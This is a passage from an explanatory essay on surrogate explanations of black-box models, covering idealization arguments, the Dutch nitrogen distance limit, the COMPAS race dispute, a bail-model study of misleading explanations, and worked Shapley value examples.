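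In Fleisher's view, a false assumption can even help, by making a model simple enough to follow. It can also indicate what doesn't matter. Physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero to show that it is negligible at low pressure. Sometimes a false assumption removes real influences so that another is easier to see. To explain how vampire bats evolved to feed hungry neighbours regurgitated blood, biologists use a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the long-run benefit of sharing clearer. Fleisher finds the same advantages in LIME, which uses a simple weighted sum, greys out the unimportant parts of a photograph, and concentrates on small changes to a case, the kind a loan applicant is most likely to make.

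The comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist knows that molecules attract each other, and so recognises that setting the attraction to zero is a deliberate falsehood. A loan applicant who sees a weight of zero lacks that background, and the zero may mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the surrogate assigns its weight to a companion feature. Fleisher treats the three benefits as evidence that can be overturned, because a plainly mistaken model can also be simple.

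Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that surrogates can't explain because they are inaccurate. But it doesn't show that the parole clerk's GED rule explains the judge's decision, because inaccuracy was never the problem with that rule. The rule fails Fleisher's own definition because it carries no information about what would change the decision.

Fleisher responds to the worry that a surrogate may be a just-so story by arguing that scientists are in much the same position with all their models, and judge them by how well they predict and explain. An analyst who can experiment on *f* directly needs such indirect signs less than a biologist studying how bats evolved does. Fleisher grants that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present, but claims that nothing rules them out in principle. Each explanation therefore still has to be checked.

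### The Dutch nitrogen limit

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a simplification that failed. Nitrogen from traffic and farms drifts through the air and damages protected nature where it lands. A Dutch model counted nitrogen from roads only up to 5 km away but counted nitrogen from farms over much longer distances, so it overstated the farms' share of the damage. The gas law is also false, so falsehood alone can't be why the nitrogen model failed.

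*Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen* (Roest, van der Maas et al., 2021), a report from the Dutch public health institute, gives figures that show why the limit could look harmless. Its example source emits about 850 kg of nitrogen oxides a year. At 5 km it deposits 0.03 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, less than 1/1,700 of the amount at 50 metres. But these small deposits cover a very large area, and only 6% of the nitrogen lands within 5 km. For ammonia, which livestock sheds emit, the share is 16%.

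The 5 km limit was a policy choice that applied to permits for individual projects, while national monitoring tracked nitrogen from traffic across the whole country. The limit would have made almost no difference to someone who wanted to know which hectares a road affects most. But a permit office asks whether a project adds nitrogen to a nature reserve, and for a reserve 10 km from the road, the calculation gave zero no matter how much traffic the road carried. The example source deposits about 0.01 moles per hectare at that distance. The calculation would have counted deposits as small as 0.005 moles per hectare if they came from a farm or a factory.

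The Raad van State (2023), the highest Dutch administrative court, recalled that it had ruled in January 2021, in a case about a motorway extension, that the 5 km limit was insufficiently justified. The cabinet then set a 25 km limit for every kind of source. The court accepted this, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The new limit still omits most of the nitrogen, since only 11% of the oxides and 27% of the ammonia in Roest and colleagues' example land within 20 km. But it removes the difference between the rules for roads and farms that people were arguing about.

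### Sullivan's conditions for a successful simplification

Sullivan sets four conditions for an explanation method:

1. The explanation has a purpose that suits the setting, such as finding faults in a model or telling an applicant what to change.
2. The way the method simplifies has a justification and fits that purpose.
3. A testable rule captures what the simplification has to preserve, and the method passes the test.
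4. The people who receive the explanation can recognise its purpose and its limits.

How much the method may leave out depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know how *f* behaves can ignore real-world relationships between features if *f* ignores them, but an applicant who wants a different result has to take them into account.

For the justification, Sullivan tries out an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She then considers how to test whether a surrogate meets that standard. Her "map" rule requires *h* and *f* to agree on every input:

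$$h(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Her "elimination" rule concerns $I_h$, the set of features that *h* treats as irrelevant. Deleting any of them from the full set of inputs $X$ must leave the black box's output unchanged:

$$f(X \setminus Y) = f(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_h$$

A weaker, probabilistic version of either rule requires it to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

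For the recorded applicants with LSAT scores above 170, the honours rule passes the map test but fails the elimination test. The rule treats GPA as irrelevant, but the network rejects an admitted applicant if an analyst lowers her GPA to 3.0 and leaves her honours entry unchanged.

Elimination also has gaps. A surrogate that uses every feature passes automatically because there is nothing to eliminate, so the test also needs Strevens's requirement of the smallest sufficient set. The test doesn't check whether the surrogate's numbers are right. The line fitted at an LSAT score of 165 passes because it uses both of the network's real inputs, but it gives an applicant with a 175 the wrong target. A network with a fixed number of inputs also needs some value in place of a deleted one, so the result can depend on which value the tester chooses.

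Sullivan concludes that "idealization failure" is common in LIME and in SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, which is too low to satisfy map, and she suspects a probabilistic threshold of 0.8 is too low for a causal claim. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination. Her evidence on this point is indirect and includes classifiers that researchers built to fool both methods. These classifiers show that a surrogate can hide the feature *f* relies on, but not how often this happens with ordinary models.

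One of her remedies is to use several methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible theories of bonding. She acknowledges that this would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and that several explanations at once can confuse people.

### When several surrogates fit equally well

Páez also defends simple surrogates in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, but denies that they are idealizations of Strevens's kind. In a given context, a factor either makes a difference to an outcome or it doesn't, yet many short rule lists or decision trees can be equally accurate while using different features. Páez argues that we know of no truth that would let us choose between them, and that they are valuable for what they help people do. A developer should choose a surrogate that lets its intended users draw correct inferences about the black box and manipulate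 it successfully.

However, which features *f* uses is a matter of fact, and experiments on *f* can reveal it. A surrogate must also identify the right features to meet Páez's practical standard, because a user who tries to change the output by relying on the wrong ones will fail.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish, provides a formal way to include such uses in the score. It judges a surrogate by its answers to a chosen range of questions about the model:

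$$L_\mu(h) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(f), q(h))\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $q(f)$ the true answer, $q(h)$ the surrogate's answer and $D$ the size of the error. The distribution $\mu$ gives how often each question comes up. If every question is about the network's output on a case drawn from the data, a low $L_\mu$ is the same as high fidelity. But $\mu$ can also include questions about interventions, such as what the network would do if an applicant's grades fell and her honours entry stayed the same.

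Suppose $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and all the questions concern applicants with LSAT scores above 170. On recorded applicants, the honours rule and the rule "admit at a GPA of 3.4 or more" both have an $L_\mu$ of 0. If half the questions concern applicants whose honours entry an analyst has changed to contradict their grades, the honours rule gets all of those wrong and its $L_\mu$ rises to 0.5, while the GPA rule's $L_\mu$ stays at 0.

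A defence of surrogates therefore has to test whether a simplification keeps the dependencies that a person is asking about. If it does, it explains the output to that person. A surrogate that passes this test for one question or applicant may fail it for another, and several surrogates may still be tied even after a wider range of questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations, since choosing one would be arbitrary.

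### High fidelity with the dependency missing

A surrogate can have high fidelity and fail this test even when the features are unrelated to each other. Suppose *f* takes two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and returns

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_1x_2$$

The best linear surrogate is $h = 3x_1$. The variance of *f* is 9 + 1 = 10 and the surrogate explains 9 of it, so its $R^2$ against *f* is 0.9. It gives $x_2$ no weight. But when $x_1$ is +1, *f* returns 4 if $x_2$ is +1 and 2 if $x_2$ is −1, so changing $x_2$ can double the output.

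Conversely, a surrogate that is always five points too high never matches *f*, but it correctly predicts the effect of every change.

Eshbaugh looked for a related loss in trained networks, asking whether a linear surrogate keeps whatever makes a network predict better than a straight line. On noisy artificial data following the curve $y = x\sin(x)$, a network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98. The surrogate scored about −0.01 against both the network and the data, slightly worse than always guessing the average. Its low fidelity to the network made this failure visible, but on the medical insurance data the surrogate had high fidelity and still predicted less accurately than a plain linear model.

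Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its surrogate on the two ends. The errors below are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Income group | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
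| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle and better than it at the top. No one could have told from the fidelity score whether the surrogate would predict better or worse than the network.

Eshbaugh's experiments measure accuracy about the world, so they don't test whether a surrogate identifies the features that cause the network's output. The insurance surrogate might correctly show that a higher age raises the network's estimate. But it can't explain why the network predicts costs better than a straight line does, because the surrogate is itself a straight line.

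### Explanations that help doctors

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be worth having even if they don't replicate a system's reasoning. In a study it cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system's output came with a saliency mask, an overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the output. Experts in the study who were given explanations were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

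The gain shows that the masks were useful, but not that they were faithful. A marked patch may prompt a radiologist to look again and recognise a lesion from her own training, whatever the network relied on. Saliency maps are also computed from a network's internal gradients instead of a second model, so the result may not apply to surrogates. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine or worsened the joint performance of person and machine.

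Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They count this as a degree of causal understanding, and it is the same kind of ability that the gas law gives a student.

They also argue that a post hoc explanation can help a clinician justify a decision, since a good justification need not be the actual reason. In a footnote they concede a drawback, using the example of a manager who rejects an upgrade to an organisation's technical systems. The manager cites a lack of money but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. A lack of money is a good reason to reject the upgrade, but the manager would still reject it if a colleague found the money.

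## Race in two risk scores: COMPAS and an experimental bail model

When American courts use a risk score to help decide whom to release before trial, critics often want to know whether the score uses race. A surrogate can include race when the score doesn't use it, because race is correlated with something the score does use. It can also omit race when the score uses it, because other features carry the same information. A long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score, is about whether the first error occurred. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately produced the second in an experiment on bail decisions.

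### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which sells it and now trades as equivant, calculates the rating from criminal records and a questionnaire. In 2016 the company told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that the formula includes factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. COMPAS is a black box mainly because of this secrecy, since it came out of sociological research rather than machine learning. It is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study from the University of New Mexico, evaluates it at a county jail.

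ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants whom the county had scored before trial. The regression estimates $p$, the probability that a defendant's score is medium or high, meaning 5 or more:

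$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,B + 1.308\,Y - 1.356\,O + 0.269\,N + 0.686\,R + \dots$$

$B$ is 1 for a Black defendant, $Y$ is 1 for someone under 25, $O$ is 1 for someone over 45, $N$ is the number of prior offences, and $R$ is 1 for someone who reoffended within two years of being scored. The remaining terms cover gender, other racial groups and the seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features. The coefficients give this figure for men aged 25 to 45 who face a felony charge, have no prior offences and don't reoffend. In the regression, a white man in this group has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score, and a Black man has a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. If both men had five prior offences, the chances would be 45.5% and 57.3%, and the Black man's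 would be only 26% higher. The race coefficient is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling.

ProPublica was looking for a disparity and did not try to recover the COMPAS formula. It called race "quite predictive of a higher score", which is a statement about association. But its regression has the form of a surrogate *h* because it approximates COMPAS's outputs from a few readable features, and a reader can easily mistake the weight on race for a fact about how COMPAS works.

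Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that an accurate model containing race doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race, because other models without race may fit the scores almost as well. They do not dispute the association, since they also found a large coefficient for race when they repeated the regression on slightly different data.

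One of ProPublica's own coefficients supports them. Reoffending within two years has a coefficient of 0.686, which is larger than the one for race and corresponds to roughly double the odds of a medium or high score. Yet COMPAS cannot use this feature, because nobody knows whether a person will reoffend when COMPAS calculates the score, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) pointed out in an earlier version of their paper. People who go on to reoffend presumably tend to have other characteristics that raise their scores. ProPublica had a good reason to include the feature, which was to rule out different rates of reoffending as the source of the gap. But the coefficient shows that a feature can have a large and statistically significant weight in this regression without being an input to the score.

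### How age can look like race

Black defendants in the Broward County data had a median age of 27 when COMPAS scored them, compared with 33 for white defendants. COMPAS gives younger people higher scores, so if a regression doesn't adjust for age accurately, some of the effect of age will appear as an effect of race.

ProPublica divided defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A 27-year-old and a 33-year-old are in the same band, so the regression treats them as the same age. Rudin and colleagues think COMPAS distinguishes between them and tried to work out how.

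Their method relies on Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a weighted sum. According to the guide, a higher age and a later first arrest lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. Someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores (the unrounded numbers behind the 1-to-10 ratings) against age and looked at the lower edge of the cloud of points. If the guide were literally correct, the edge would be a straight line. Instead it was bent. Using 100 people near the edge, they estimated that age $a$ contributes about

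$$f_{\text{age}}(a) = \begin{cases} -0.056a - 0.181 & a \le 33.27 \\ -0.033a - 0.961 & 33.27 < a < 49.82 \\ -0.021a - 1.534 & a \ge 49.82 \end{cases}$$

to the general score. Each additional year lowers a young defendant's raw score by 0.056 but an older defendant's by only 0.021.

An invented example shows how broad age bands can affect a regression when the score follows a curve like this. Suppose the score depends only on age. Three Black defendants are 27, 27 and 33, and three white defendants are 27, 33 and 33. The average ages are 29 and 31, so the average scores differ by 2 × 0.056 = 0.112. All six people are in the 25-to-45 band, so only race can account for the difference in the regression, and it gets a coefficient of 0.112. If an analyst replaces the band with exact age, the race coefficient drops to zero.

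The adjustment was too coarse to remove the confounding. Criminal history can cause the same problem. Rudin and colleagues report that Black defendants tend to have longer criminal histories, and ProPublica adjusted for the number of prior offences. But the general score also depends on how often someone has been sent to jail for 30 days or more, sent to prison or put on probation. Two defendants with three prior offences each can differ on all of these, and if the difference is correlated with race, the regression will again attribute its effect on the score to race.

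### How much the reconstruction settles

To see whether race still mattered after a better adjustment for age, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score. They then used four methods to predict the remainder from criminal history and other features, with and without race. They also ran the same comparison for age, to check that the subtraction had removed its influence. These are the root mean squared errors for the general score:

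| Method | Without race | With race | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.507 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.518 |

Race made little difference to the error. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

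The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Adding race lowered the error with every method, by 0.009 to 0.015, while adding age lowered it by only 0.003 to 0.006. For the violent score, a separate COMPAS rating, the two improvements were about the same size. A small change in the average error can also accompany a noticeable difference between groups. If two equally large groups differed by a quarter of a point that the other features could not explain, adding group membership would lower the error by about as much as adding race did with boosted trees. On the reconstructed curve, a quarter of a point corresponds to an age difference of more than four years among young defendants.

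Even a clear association would not show that COMPAS uses race, because ProPublica's data lack many of the answers that COMPAS does use. The general score draws on 12 items about work and education and 10 about substance abuse, and Rudin and colleagues had none of them. If answers about jobs and schooling are correlated with race, race will help to predict the remainder whether or not COMPAS uses it. Rudin and colleagues reject other researchers' earlier attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's features for the same reason. Their own method avoids part of this problem by using only people at the lower edge, but they have to assume that those people also scored zero on everything missing from the data. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the result.

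Northpointe did not accept the reconstruction. Two of its staff, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the equation in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, which Rudin, Wang and Coker had mistaken for a technical one. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may indeed transform age in a nonlinear way, as they had inferred. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges as the reconstruction had. When Rudin and colleagues redid their analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between COMPAS scores and criminal history. The surprisingly weak relationship they had found earlier may therefore have come partly from their data.

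The number of inputs has also caused confusion. Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137 variables, the number of items in its questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure needs rather than risk. But one input may summarise several answers, and Rudin and colleagues count as many as 26 answers behind the violent score.

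ProPublica's data and statistics have drawn separate criticism. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder, concludes that ProPublica failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. Rudin and colleagues checked one of the pairs of defendants ProPublica used as illustrations. ProPublica listed three drink-driving offences for the white man, who had the lowest possible score, but the county's database showed only two cases with such charges, both on the same day.

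ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression, saying that Black defendants have greater odds of a high score "that cannot be explained by these other factors". This is correct for the factors in the regression, as ProPublica measured them, but another factor might explain the gap, or a finer measure of age might reduce it. Rudin and colleagues have shown that the regression can't establish that race plays a part, but they haven't shown that it plays none. The published description of the score contains no race term, but it does include answers about work and education that might partly stand in for race.

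### Unequal errors without race as an input

ProPublica's best-known finding is a count of errors and doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants, or 45%, and to 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Anyone with the scores and the later records can count these errors without knowing how COMPAS works.

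A formula can produce such a gap without any information about race. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, by about 10 percentage points. The gap in ProPublica's figures for COMPAS is about twice as large. Rudin and colleagues also cite other work where a simple model using age and prior offences was as unequal as COMPAS.

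They use this result to argue that ProPublica's two analyses conflict. By adjusting for age and criminal history in the regression, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two factors would be acceptable. But such a score can fail ProPublica's comparison of error rates. This is a fair criticism of ProPublica's reasoning, but the unequal errors remain, and someone who stays in jail because of a mistaken high score is harmed in the same way whether the formula used race or age.

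The distinction matters more for what a court should do about the errors. If race was never an input, the court could not fix them by removing it, and would have to change the weight on age, the cut-off for a high score or the way judges use the score. Race could also be a world-level cause of high scores without being a model-level cause. If the police in some area arrested Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, Black residents would have longer arrest records and get higher scores from a formula that does not use race.

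Northpointe defended COMPAS with a different comparison. In ProPublica's count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. A high score therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, even though the errors fell unequally. Knowing the formula's inputs wouldn't settle which comparison matters more, because that is a question about fairness.

Publishing the formula would still show whether it uses race. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show a decision tree that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes. It predicts no arrest for other people aged 26 or over, and uses prior and juvenile crimes to make predictions for the rest. Any reader can see that race isn't used. Alexandra Chouldechova objects in her commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*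 (2020) that some kinds of bias may be no easier to detect in a simple model, and that simple statistics have revealed serious unfairness in other systems. These positions are compatible, because people who can read a formula and see what it uses still have to compare outcomes to find out whom it affects.

Secrecy has also prevented individuals from testing their own scores. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was refused parole and then noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. To show this, someone would have had to correct the entry, recalculate the score and compare the two. Northpointe says agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring process, but this access doesn't extend to the people COMPAS scores.

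### A bail model built to use race

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied the opposite mistake with a model whose inputs they controlled. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom courts in several US states had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features, including race, gender, housing, family, the current charge and past crimes. Each also had a label, which was "risky" if the defendant had fled or committed a new crime.

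They first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender. The students most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had previously been in jail and whether they had previously failed to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model *f* that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring both features the students wanted. One of its rules labelled a Black defendant risky if he was male and didn't pay rent. The model was 83.28% accurate on defendants it had not seen in training. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out what they thought of it, while for everyone else it served as a black box.

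Next they fitted three surrogates to the outputs of *f* by adapting MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a tool that searches for a short set of if-then rules with high fidelity. Their version could exclude chosen features from the rules and favor rules that included others. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either *f* itself or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

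| What the student saw | Race and gender | Past jail and failure to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model *f* | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Most students who saw rules without race and gender would have deployed it, but hardly any of those who saw rules with these features would have. In their written answers, the students mainly explained their decisions by the presence or absence of the two features. Fidelity did not help reveal the problem. The test set contained about 8,000 defendants, so the second surrogate disagreed with *f* on about 90 of them and the third on about 145.

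The researchers had told every student beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Many still treated the absence of race from the rules as a reason to trust the model. Since every student got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. A more specific warning, that the model might use race even though the rules don't mention it, might have worked better.

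The study is small. If the 41 students were split about equally, each group had around ten people, and 9.1% was a single student. The true proportion of such students who would trust *f* after seeing that explanation could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. The main contrast is still too large to put down to chance. If the explanations made no difference, two groups of ten would split as unevenly as one student trusting *f* in one group and nine in the other only about once in a thousand experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% amounts to about two people, so it is weak evidence for Lakkaraju and Bastani's suggestion that including the features students wanted raised trust further.

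The participants were law students, not judges, and they made a hypothetical choice in an online survey. The surrogates were also designed to mislead. The results show that someone who wants to hide a model's use of race can do so with almost no loss of fidelity, but they don't show how often an ordinary surrogate would hide it by accident.

### Perfect fidelity with a different feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can mislead in this way even if it never disagrees with the model. Their proof uses the same two functions as Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani's example of perfectly correlated features. Here users want the model to use $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. The black box reads only the forbidden input and the surrogate reads only the desired one:

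$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0] \qquad\qquad h(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share of cases on which the two disagree is

$$1 - \text{fidelity}(h) = P\big(\mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0] \ne \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0]\big) = P\big(\mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0] \ne \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]\big) = 0$$

The second step replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which is valid because they are equal in every case. The last probability is zero because a value cannot differ from itself. Fidelity is therefore exactly 1, although *h* and *f* share no inputs.

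The two functions disagree only where one input is negative and the other is not, and more data of the same kind would never include such a case. Fidelity therefore can't be used to decide which input deserves the credit, and attribution methods based on Shapley values need a further rule to divide the credit between them.

Real features are seldom exact copies, and fidelity falls as they come apart. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both follow bell curves centred on zero and are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

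$$\text{fidelity}(h) = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.99 the fidelity is 95.5%, and at 0.9 it is 85.6%. A single imperfectly correlated feature would therefore be unlikely to reach the 98% of the bail experiment. But a surrogate can combine many features, which together may provide much more information than any one of them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's more general theorem covers this case. A misleading explanation exists when the visible features contain enough information to rebuild the hidden one, or at least the part of it that affects the model's output. For example, someone's postcode may indicate their race. Let $L$ be the share of cases on which two models disagree, $h^*$ the best readable surrogate with no restrictions, and $h_+$ the best one without the forbidden features. Then

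$$L(h_+, f) \le L(h^*, f) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

$\epsilon_R$ is how often *f* disagrees with the best model of any complexity that avoids the forbidden features. It is small if the remaining features can stand in for the forbidden ones. $\epsilon_A$ is how much more a readable explanation disagrees with that restricted model when the explanation must avoid the forbidden features too. It should also be small, because the restricted model doesn't use them. For example, if $h^*$ disagrees with *f* on 1% of cases, and $\epsilon_R$ is 0.5% and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.2%, then some readable surrogate without the forbidden features will disagree with *f* on at most 2.2% of cases.

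The proof uses the fact that if two models give different answers on a case, a third model must disagree with at least one of them. It replaces *f* with the restricted model and then switches back, so $\epsilon_R$ counts twice.

A surrogate that ignores race can also have high fidelity for the simpler reason that race changes the output of *f* for only a few defendants. The surrogate gets those few wrong but still matches *f* on nearly everyone. A fidelity of 98.2% is consistent with either cause. In both cases, the explanation is false for the defendants whose result depends on their race.

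### Asking the surrogate about race

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried letting people question the surrogate. With MUSE, a judge can ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders and get a set of rules for each group. The six students who had not taken part in the main test explored *f* this way, and only one (16.7%) said they would trust it. This is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself, but six people are too few for a precise comparison.

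The method worked here partly because the students already suspected that race and gender might matter. It would be less useful for a feature nobody thought to ask about, such as the metal token the pneumonia detector relied on.

MUSE could also mislead people about a model that doesn't use race. It fits its rules to the model's outputs, so if two groups differ in age or criminal history, it may find different rules for them even when the model applies one formula to everybody. A judge who used MUSE to explain COMPAS could get an answer much like ProPublica's regression. The second surrogate in the bail experiment, which included race and gender, was right that *f* used them, but not because of its 98.9% fidelity. An analyst with access to *f* could find out whether it uses race by changing only the race entry in each defendant's file and counting how many predictions change.

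## An input the model ignores: how Shapley values can give it credit

Changing one entry at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model labels a defendant risky if he has either an earlier arrest or no fixed address. If he has both, changing either entry alone leaves the output the same. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), one of the most popular explanation tools, addresses this by considering the features in every combination. It gives each feature a number, and these add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. An input that *f* never uses should presumably get zero, and in one version of the method it always does. In another version, it can get as much credit as the input that *f* does use.

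### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide money among people who earn it together. Suppose a singer earns 100 alone, a pianist earns 50 alone, and together they earn 210. If the singer starts, the singer contributes 100 and the pianist adds 110. If the pianist starts, the pianist contributes 50 and the singer adds 160. The Shapley value is each person's average contribution over the two orders, which gives the singer 130 and the pianist 80.

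For $M$ players, let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ earns by itself. Player $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $j$ adds to the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of that player's shares in each.

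To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the money. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ groups, so a version called KernelSHAP usually samples some of them and fits a weighted sum to the results. The output is a surrogate *h* much like LIME's. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the two methods make different comparisons. If *f* predicts the probability that a driver will crash, SHAP explains how this driver differs from the average driver, while LIME explains how she differs from similar drivers.

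A singer can perform without a pianist, but most models cannot run with half their inputs missing. The analyst has to decide what to put in place of the features outside $S$, which I'll write as $\bar S$ below. There are two main choices:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version averages *f* over cases that share the known values. The interventional version, also called marginal, keeps the known values and copies the rest from randomly chosen cases, whether or not they fit together. Suppose we know that someone is 14 but not whether they have a driving licence. The conditional version fills in "no", while the interventional version fills in "yes" as often as people in the whole dataset have a licence. If the features are independent, the two versions agree.

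### Two coins that always match

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two binary features that are always equal, like two fair coins that always land the same way. Heads is 1, tails is 0, and the model *f* returns the value of the first coin and ignores the second. When both coins land heads, *f* returns 1, which is 0.5 above its average output. Shapley values divide this 0.5 between the coins.

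| Coins known | *v*, conditional | *v*, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the second coin is known and the first is missing. Under conditioning, heads on the second coin means the first is also heads, so *f* returns 1. The interventional version draws the first coin at random, regardless of the second, so *f* returns 1 half the time.

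With two players, each order has a weight of one half. The conditional shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

and the interventional shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.5 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

Conditioning gives half the credit to the second coin, which *f* does not use. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the rule applies to $v$, not to *f*. Under conditioning, adding the second coin to an empty group raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1.

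The features need not be exact copies for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model with two features that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a weight of $\beta_2$, the conditional share of the first is

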